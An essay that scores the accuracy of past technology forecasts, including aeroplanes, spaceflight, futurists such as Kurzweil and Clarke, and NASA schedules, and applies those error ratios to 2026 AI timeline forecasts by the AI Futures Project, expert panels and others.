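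Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think many people stop at this reason to expect slow progress, when they should also ask whether testing itself could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI would remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years. The comparison with flight gives it some support, because an aeroplane could not build an airfield, teach its owner to fly or design a cheaper aeroplane. AI can already do some of the equivalent work, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's systems and explaining to staff how to use it. If AI also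 takes over AI research, it will improve the technology as well as help to spread it.

How much this matters depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: four for work such as design, analysis and paperwork, and six for waiting to see what happens to patients. If AI does the work ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years (4 ÷ 10 + 6). Even if the work took no time, the six years of waiting would remain. Shortening the wait would require regulators to accept shorter trials or simulations. AI could help make the case for these, but the decision would still be up to the regulators.

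There is also disagreement about whether AI can yet improve itself in this way. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between such research and tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so the result describes only what agents can do now. It is compatible with OpenAI's announcement of a research intern, which covered only well-defined tasks.

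The growth of the airlines suggests another way AI could spread quickly. Millions of people began to fly without learning to be pilots, because new companies flew the planes for them. A new company built around AI could likewise sell legal advice directly to the public, without waiting for established law firms to reorganise. The law would have to allow this, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that bans on AI legal advice already exist.

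## Which forecasters and methods did best

The ten forecasts about the effects of flight were ones that people happened to remember. Several researchers have scored large sets of forecasts, mostly about other technologies, which gives a better idea of how often such forecasts succeed.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers the decades in which the aeroplane arrived. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) scores a list of 100 "very likely" innovations from Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 1990s predictions about ground warfare in 2020. The table also includes the studies by Fye et al. and Mullins.

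| Study | Forecasts | Judges | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Wise | Under half |
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for the year 2000 | Eight technologists and futurists | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | Technology forecasts, mostly for the next 20 years | The researchers | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 for ten or more years ahead | Mullins's team | About a third |
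| Kott and Perconti | 81 made in the 1990s for 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% |

### How the rules change the score

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the rules about timing. Mullins worked on both studies that used the 30% rule, which gives credit only if the event happens close to the forecast date. Kott and Perconti gave credit if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. By their rule, a 1960 forecast of supersonic airliners would get full credit because of Concorde, even though few airlines bought it.

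Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this. Armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, and the two wanted to judge forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics. But they also dropped statements that were too vague, and didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Some of the 81 forecasts contradict each other. One writer said that no vehicle or aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun by 2020, while a novelist gave one to a flying gunship, so one of them was bound to be right.

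The 76% is an average that gives partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. If every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success, the figure rises to 81%. It reaches 89% if a forecast only has to name a line of research that has made significant progress and still attracts money. Forecasts of fusion power would pass that test, although no fusion plant supplies electricity. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, gives the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on the definition.

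Albright's rule was stricter than it looks. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that each judge rated every innovation from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a ridiculous one). A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. If five judges gave a 2, meaning the innovation had arrived, and three gave a 3, meaning "not yet", the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, even though most judges thought it had come true.

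### Computers were easier to forecast than aircraft

Albright divided the 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but no other field, including aerospace, did better than 50%. These percentages are rough because the average field had only about eleven forecasts. The judges gave their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst forecasts were about putting people into hibernation.

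Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare scored 87%, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 65%. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

The forecasters who relied on computer trends did well partly because those trends continued. Albright suggested that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could see where they were heading. That can't fully explain their success, because the airspeed record had also been rising for half a century by then, yet it has risen by only about 6% since 1965.

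### Whether experts did better

Wise found that people with general technical knowledge predicted at most slightly better than others, and that specialists in the field did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same came true about as often as predictions of change. So neither trusting specialists nor assuming that things would stay the same would have worked reliably. The sceptics of 1901 fit this pattern, since the engineer Melville was as badly wrong about aeroplanes as the astronomer Newcomb.

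Fye et al. found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Wise's result combines these two skills. Of the nine forecast features Fye et al. tested, only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. The forecasts' success rate fell sharply at horizons beyond ten years, even though the 30% rule allows more error at longer horizons. Mullins found no such fall, and the two studies used different forecasts, so it is hard to say how quickly accuracy declines.

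Kott and Perconti describe a much smaller study. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. The forecasters were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5% of the time.

Experts can do better than chance and still be much too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, but only about 45 did. He supports his reading with a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the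 innovations on the main list more than 83%.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts that past forecasters were overconfident. But he argues that being right 40 to 50% of the time about things that were not obvious is still useful to anyone who ignores their stated confidence.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought seriously about the future but were not famous for predicting it correctly. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions for at least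 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the unclear cases | Success rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers differed more on predictions that Arb judged difficult because they went beyond existing trends or were oddly detailed. With unclear cases excluded, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The choice of writers may have raised their scores, because a novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly was less likely to stay famous.

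In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. His forecast was much better than that of the space panel in a RAND study he took part in that year, which expected people on Mars by 1990. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then a few landers had reached the planet, but no rover had driven on it.

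Heinlein's marks depend heavily on how one reads him. In 1949 he wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik launched only eight years later, and the person who collected the data replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. In the text just before the prediction, a couple discuss an invitation to visit an elderly aunt on the Moon.

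Heinlein also wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door and was "yours when you pay for it." Arb took this as a forecast of commercial flights to other planets, but the same reader thought Heinlein meant that engineers could do it as soon as someone provided the money. On that reading, nobody can score the forecast until someone funds an attempt.

Others who graded Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 disagreed just as strongly. In 1997, a critic named Rye called them laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright reviewed them again in the same format in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* and found them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate".

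### One forecaster, marked at 86% and 7%

Assessments of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, vary even more widely. Peter Diamandis, who founded an institute with him, credits him with 86% accuracy. Karnofsky cites two projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His forecasts for 2009 were true about as often as false, but his forecasts for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

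A harsher reviewer took each statement on the list Diamandis had cited literally, gave no credit for near misses, and found only 4 of 59 predictions (7%) correct. The reviewer also reanalyzed the data on the 2019 forecasts, averaging the marks for each prediction instead of adding up all the votes. By that method, only 3 of the 105 predictions were clearly true and 32 were clearly false.

Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy went wrong because he overstated the current rate of increase and then assumed that it would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would grow by more than a year every year. Life expectancy in the United States was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually.

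The reviewer graded several other well-known futurists, and none scored above 10%. Gerard O'Neill, who had suggested a space colony by 1988, later predicted many colonies by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year.

The reviewer also looked at people with better records. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about the computer industry and got about half right. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that foresaw how the web browser could become more important than any operating system. According to the reviewer, these people understood their subject in detail and studied their own past mistakes, while the futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

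The economist Bryan Caplan did better still by a different method, betting mostly against people who had made extreme claims. He won all 23 of his settled public bets. He was lucky at least once, since he had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Caplan's method works well for rejecting bad forecasts, but it would rarely predict a major change before most people expected it.

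The reviewer chose the accurate forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, so their success does not show that expertise usually helps. Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft and had access to the same kind of information as Gates, yet he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share. Wise's comparison of experts with non-experts is the better test because it included both right and wrong forecasts.

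Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, judged about 80% of the long-range predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate, according to the Wilson Quarterly. Wells foresaw motorways, spreading cities and mechanised war. But he expected greater New York to have 40 million people, when it had 19 million at the time Crabtree wrote in 2007, and he apparently never imagined women going to work in nearly the same numbers as men. "At least partly right" is also a generous standard, and people still assess the book partly because so much of it came true.

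### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Brooks grades his own forecasts on both AI and human spaceflight. The table shows some of the forecasts he made on 1 January 2018 and how they stood eight years later.

| Forecast | Date | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–27 | Large language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a large US city | 2032 or later | Already running, with remote human help |
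| Talking assistant that keeps track of long-term context, in use | 2025 | Brooks says not yet |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | 2025 or later | Not yet |
| People reach orbit on a US rocket again | 2019–21 | SpaceX, 2020 |
| A second US company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing, 2024 |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later crews | 2026 or later | Not yet, and many years away |
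| Permanent colony on Mars | 2036 or later | Brooks now expects none before 2050 |

SpaceX had promised to land cargo on Mars in 2022. Brooks doubled the wait from four years to eight and forecast "2026 or later", but eight years was still too short. He counts his Mars dates as too optimistic, which is stricter than his wording requires, because an "or later" forecast is wrong only if the event comes early.

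He is less strict with himself about taxis. Waymo's San Francisco service closely resembles the one he expected no earlier than 2032, but he does not count it as driverless because the cars sometimes get guidance from remote staff. His success with large language models is also debatable. He admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date, and language models are a form of deep learning. But he may have been too hard on himself about talking assistants, since ChatGPT became able to draw on earlier conversations in 2025.

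Brooks did much better than the people selling self-driving cars. He tracks 20 forecasts about the cars, mostly by company executives, that he collected in 2017. The deadlines for 18 had passed by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those 18 came true.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review published by an investor, also grades its own forecasts, which look only twelve months ahead. It counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, and two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten from 2025. Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, so a hit rate of about half is better than it sounds. But it also suggests that AI is not easy to forecast even a year ahead.

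### Ranking the methods

The table applies the 30% rule to dated forecasts of flight and spaceflight, grouped by method. There are only three examples of trend extrapolation for flight, so that row uses Mullins's figures for all subjects. Cayley's forecast of air travel counts as an engine threshold, not an inventor's date. "Too soon" means that forecasters expected the event earlier than it happened.

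| Rank | Method | Success rate | Usual error | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trend curves | 48% | Evenly split, among events that happened | 80 |
| 2 | Dates from inventors and enthusiasts | 43% | Too soon | 14 |
| 3 | Expert panel (RAND, 1964) | At most 27% | Too soon | 15 |
| 4 | Official schedules with funding | 9% | Too soon | 11 |
| 5 | Official schedules without funding | 0% | Too soon | 3 |
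| 5 | Engine thresholds | 0% | Too soon | 1 |
| Unranked | Arguments that flight was impossible | 0% | Too pessimistic | 9 |

Engine thresholds and unfunded schedules can't be ranked as forecasting methods because the record has only one forecast of the first kind and three of the second. The arguments for impossibility can't be ranked either, because they are famous for having failed and most gave no date.

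The first-place ranking of trend curves is also doubtful. Mullins's 80 forecasts came from only three documents, which varied widely in accuracy, so three other documents could have given a very different average. One of the three trend forecasts about flight succeeded, the Air Force curve of 1953, and nobody has found the original of that curve.

The inventors scored higher than the expert panel, but the true order could easily be the reverse. With 6 successes in 14, the inventors' underlying success rate could be from about 21% to 67%. The panel's could be from about 11% to 52%, even with the maximum of 4 successes in 15. The inventors also benefit from selection, because people kept their best remarks as well as their worst. The 30% rule also puts the panel at a disadvantage. For example, the panel expected an American rendezvous in orbit in 1967, three years ahead, and this forecast counts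 as wrong because the rendezvous took place in December 1965. If the rule allowed an error of three years at any horizon, at least six of the panel's 15 forecasts would succeed.

The low rank of funded schedules is more secure. The 11 cases are five NASA programmes and six SpaceX milestones, and only Apollo met the 30% rule. All the others ran late, and a consistent error is easier to correct than one that could go either way. If NASA had multiplied its original estimates by 1.6, the shuttle, the space station and the SLS rocket would all have met the rule, but Apollo would have missed it by finishing too early. This test favours the correction, because the 1.6 comes from those same four programmes.

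## Whether the record should widen or narrow AI timelines

Multiplying a NASA schedule by 1.6 gives a better date, but still only one date. Anyone planning around a forecast also needs to know how far off it could be, which depends on how much past error ratios varied. Turned round, the definition of the error ratio gives:

actual wait = forecast wait × error ratio

Nobody knows the ratio for a forecast that is still open, but we can treat it as a random draw from the ratios of old forecasts and calculate the resulting range of dates.

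### A range built from old errors

The inventors' dates, the RAND panel's medians and the funded schedules include 35 forecasts for which we can calculate an error ratio, or at least a minimum. We left out Cayley and Langley because they said only "soon". The predicted event has happened for 24 of the 35. The median ratio for those 24 is 1.4, and half lie between 0.85 and 2.2. About a tenth are below 0.4 and about a tenth are above 4.4.

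We can apply these ratios to two AI forecasts. In 2020, Biological Anchors put transformative AI about 30 years away. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project gave probabilities of 35–65% that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), so their median dates must be close to the end of 2027, about 14 months ahead.

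| Share of past ratios that were lower | Error ratio | 30 years from 2020 | 14 months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 2032 | April 2027 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 2045 | November 2027 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2062 | June 2028 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 2086 | June 2029 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 2152 | December 2031 |

The middle half of the range spans about 40 years in the 2020 forecast and 19 months in the 2026 one. A ratio of 2.2 adds 36 years to a 30-year wait but only 17 months to a 14-month wait.

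This range should replace the forecaster's own range, not be added to it, because the old ratios already include everything that went wrong. The record therefore widens some timelines and narrows others. Someone who is 80% sure that such AI will arrive between mid-2027 and the end of 2028 should widen that range a good deal. The record would slightly narrow a timeline with a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090.

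The 35 forecasts also contain less information than their number suggests. Four of them are about the first Moon landing, for example.

### Allowing for events that never came

In 11 of the 35 forecasts (31%), the event has not happened, so there is no final ratio to multiply by. We can instead give a long delay its own probability:

chance by a date = (1 − chance of long delay) × share of past ratios low enough to meet that date

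A long delay here means that the event comes after every date we are considering, if it comes at all.

| Chance of long delay | 50% date, 30-year forecast | 50% date, 14-month forecast | 75% date, 30-year forecast | 75% date, 14-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2062 | June 2028 | 2086 | June 2029 |
| 10% | 2065 | August 2028 | 2116 | August 2030 |
| 31% | 2080 | March 2029 | None | None |

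If AI has a 31% chance of a long delay, it has at most a 69% chance of arriving without one, so no date before the end of such a delay can have a 75% chance of AI arriving by then. The 31% figure is probably too high for AI, since eight of the 11 forecast events that haven't happened were crewed space projects that governments either never funded or gave up. But a zero chance of long delay would be too low for any technology that doesn't exist yet.

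The method is weakest when a forecaster has misjudged what remains to be done. If "soon" is counted as three years, Cayley's error ratio was at least 31, which would turn 14 months into 36 years. He made this mistake because he thought his gliders had already solved steering. If AI forecasters have made a similar mistake, their forecasts could still be far off despite being short. The small errors in the last column of the first table are realistic only if building such AI now is more like finishing a funded programme than like developing aircraft in 1809.

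### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters said it would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

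They changed their minds mostly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and used several methods to turn the figure, and related ones, into dates:

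| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each gain in AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
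| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence from one company, so if that evidence is misleading, they will all be wrong. At publication, the earliest date was three months away and the latest about twenty months away, so the range is proportionally wide.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he gives several reasons for having become more doubtful. One is that Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, which a company would naturally do if AI had made them more productive. In one model he uses, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

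Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own speed. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that with even a sevenfold gain, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this answer implies researchers work about 1.3 times faster and overall progress is about 1.1 times faster, although he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

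The difference between the two companies may be real, and OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. But Tadepalli's figures show how much the forecast depends on a quantity nobody has measured well. Research that would have taken 24 months at the old pace takes 14 months at 1.7 times that pace and 22 months at 1.1 times.

Other forecasters give a wide range of dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the State of AI Report's latest predictions include "AGI 2027" without defining it.

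The best-documented later date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters. Its AGI timelines appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to Lee, the panel's median date was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

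| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| State of AI Report, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
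| Tadepalli, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Expert panel, April–May | AGI, as defined above | Median 2050 |

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's, because the AI Futures Project's event is at least as demanding. However, the panel answered six months earlier, before METR's study.

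Applying past error ratios doesn't reconcile the forecasts either, because the result depends far more on the starting forecast than on any correction from the history of flight. If we start from the panel's 24-year wait, only one of the 24 known ratios, Wilbur Wright's, is low enough for AGI to arrive by the end of 2031. If we start from the 14-month wait and ignore long delays, about 90% of the ratios are low enough.

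### The case for widening

Among the 24 flight forecasts with known error ratios, eight events came earlier than forecast, one came on time and 15 came later. Forecasts about AI have also missed in both directions. In December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If the solution holds up, the error ratio is 0.06, close to Wilbur's 0.04. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

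The AI Futures Project erred the other way in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. These are error ratios of 1.5 and 1.3, a little better than NASA's usual 1.6.

One objection is that these errors are not random. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, with their six-month forecasts mostly coming true in six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, and AI experts were in between. Readers could therefore adjust a forecast's date for the bias of the group that made it, instead of widening the range. This is reasonable, but it rests on only 18 months of results, and the RAND panel's early record also looked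 good.

Overconfidence is another reason to widen AI timelines. The RAND panel's events missed their 90% dates more than twice as often as they should have. The AI Futures Project had a comparable surprise. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that its forecasters' timelines had changed little and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, but they then concluded that this had happened.

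A single surprise at 4% proves little, as did Fermi's one miss at 90%. The August model may also have been right and the November estimate wrong. Either way, the forecasters were too sure of one of them. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had also changed a lot earlier in the year, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

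Most of those misses by the RAND panel arguably came from one wrong assumption about government funding. Forecasters need wide ranges because one wrong assumption can spoil many forecasts at once. Tadepalli identifies a possible example in AI, the AI Futures Project's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. He says that people with long timelines usually dispute this step because AI may need data from outside AI research that is slow to collect, and METR's study has no evidence about the step.

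Trends also stop, as the rise in the airspeed record did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a simple projection from AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, not far below current annual world output. So either this growth slows within a few years or AI transforms the economy.

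That argument is much stronger over 30 years than over 14 months. The airspeed record rose for about six decades before it stopped, so a forecaster who assumed each year that it would rise for another year would have been right far more often than wrong. A forecast for the end of 2027 requires METR's trend to last for only about four more doublings.

Widening a short forecast also moves it later, because an event expected in 14 months can come at most 14 months early but decades late. For someone whose median date is 2050, widening adds probability to the next ten years as well as to the next century.

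### The case for narrowing

NASA's finished programmes had error ratios between 0.95 and 1.9, a much narrower range than flight forecasts in general. These programmes had funding, and engineers already understood the physics. If AI development in 2026 is like them, then 14 months of planned work should take between 13 and 27 months and finish between December 2027 and January 2029.

The comparison fails because NASA's engineers knew more about the work ahead of them than AI researchers do. They could use the rocket equation to calculate how much propellant a Moon flight needed, so the remaining work was large but definite. There is no such equation for outperforming top experts at virtually everything, and researchers may discover that the last few tasks need a new method. SpaceX understood the physics as well as NASA did, yet its median ratio was 3.2. Applying that ratio would put the arrival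 of the same AI in August 2030.

Measured thresholds are a different reason for confidence. Engine power showed that flight was out of reach in Cayley's day, which inventors' optimism could not have shown. Similarly, AI forecasters can measure computing power and task time horizons.

But a threshold is more useful for ruling an invention out than for predicting its arrival. Langley had the best engine of 1903, and his aircraft still crashed twice. When AI could complete only tasks that take people a few minutes, that was good evidence against superhuman researchers arriving the next year. Now that it completes tasks that take people a day or more, the measurements no longer rule out their arrival in 2027, but they don't show that nothing else is missing.

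Karnofsky's third argument is that we should take forecasts of transformative AI a lot more seriously than the casual guesses of the science fiction writers he had scored. Those writers gave no probabilities and did little research, whereas people who forecast transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised giving calibrated probabilities.

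Careful forecasting probably helps, and it makes mistakes easier to find. Because Cotra had written down every assumption behind Biological Anchors, others could trace most of its error to one figure for algorithmic progress. Her care did not prevent that error, though, and the RAND panel was not careless either. A record of careful forecasting also doesn't settle whom to trust now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all 38 near-term questions in the institute's 2022 tournament.

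The arguments for narrowing therefore justify a tighter range around a corrected date only for work people already know how to do. More of AI research falls into that category now than in 2020, when nobody had a detailed plan for automating it. The whole path to transformative AI doesn't obviously fall into it, because that path also requires companies, customers and regulators to act.

Mowshowitz concludes that, whichever side is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

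### Fusion as a comparison

People discuss old forecasts of flight because flight succeeded. Controlled fusion also had prominent scientists, public money and sound physics behind it. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy.

In December 2022 an experiment at the US National Ignition Facility released more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the target. If that counts as fulfilling Bhabha's forecast, his error ratio was 3.4. However, the facility used far more energy than it produced, and no fusion plant supplies electricity. If he meant useful power, the ratio is at least 3.5 and still rising.

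Fusion shows the risk of choosing a reference class made up only of technologies that succeeded. A researcher in 1955 could have compared fusion with the aeroplane or the nuclear reactor and expected success within a few years. But unlike fusion, AI in 2026 already does useful work and earns large revenues. Its closest match in the history of flight may be the aeroplane of the 1920s, which clearly worked but had not yet changed how most people travelled.

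Four other differences affect how much we should rely on flight:

| Difference | Flight and spaceflight | AI | Effect on an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | A clear day in 1903, 1957 or 1969 | No agreed test | Wider |
| Main funder | Governments, for most crewed spaceflight | Companies | Less chance of long delay |
| Demand | Often weak, as for Moon bases | Already large | Less chance of long delay |
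| Help with its own research | None | Growing | Earlier, but harder to date |

An unclear definition of the first event matters even if progress is perfectly predictable. The State of AI Report never defined AGI, so two people could watch the same AI in 2028 and disagree about whether the report had been a year early or decades early. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher is better, but it depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its AI and its staff, which no company will have to do.

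Commercial funding removes the cause of most of the space panel's failures. It doesn't remove politics. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, just as an official schedule assumes that the money will arrive, and the same correction applies:

chance of AI by a date = chance of no major slowdown × chance of AI by that date without one

If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2027, the forecasters' 35–65% would become 28–52%. This adjustment matters here because Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they persuade people, their dates will be wrong for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities.

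AI's contribution to its own research has no equivalent in aviation, and it makes forecast dates more sensitive to small errors. Mowshowitz notes that when progress is speeding up, a modest change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. AI's help could also shorten delays, because the AI available to a late project keeps improving.

### Davidson's method for combining several classes

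A forecaster can use both flight and fusion and decide how much each should count. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, sets out a formal way to do this. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what chance that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

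He began with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown chance from repeated trials. If each year is a trial, 64 years of failure give about a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, which he wrote as 1/N. In the version he preferred, this means that success has an even chance of coming within N − 1 years. After n years of failure:

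chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, for example, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. Failure lowers the estimate slowly when the first-year chance is small, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from the first few decades without success.

To choose N, he looked at four reference classes:

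| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
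| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He gave the first class the most weight but allowed for its bias towards fields that succeeded. His central figure was 1/300, and he thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable. He also tried counting trials by researchers' working years, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and by growth in computing power, which raised it to 15%. Both were growing so fast that many more trials would fit into the same period. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

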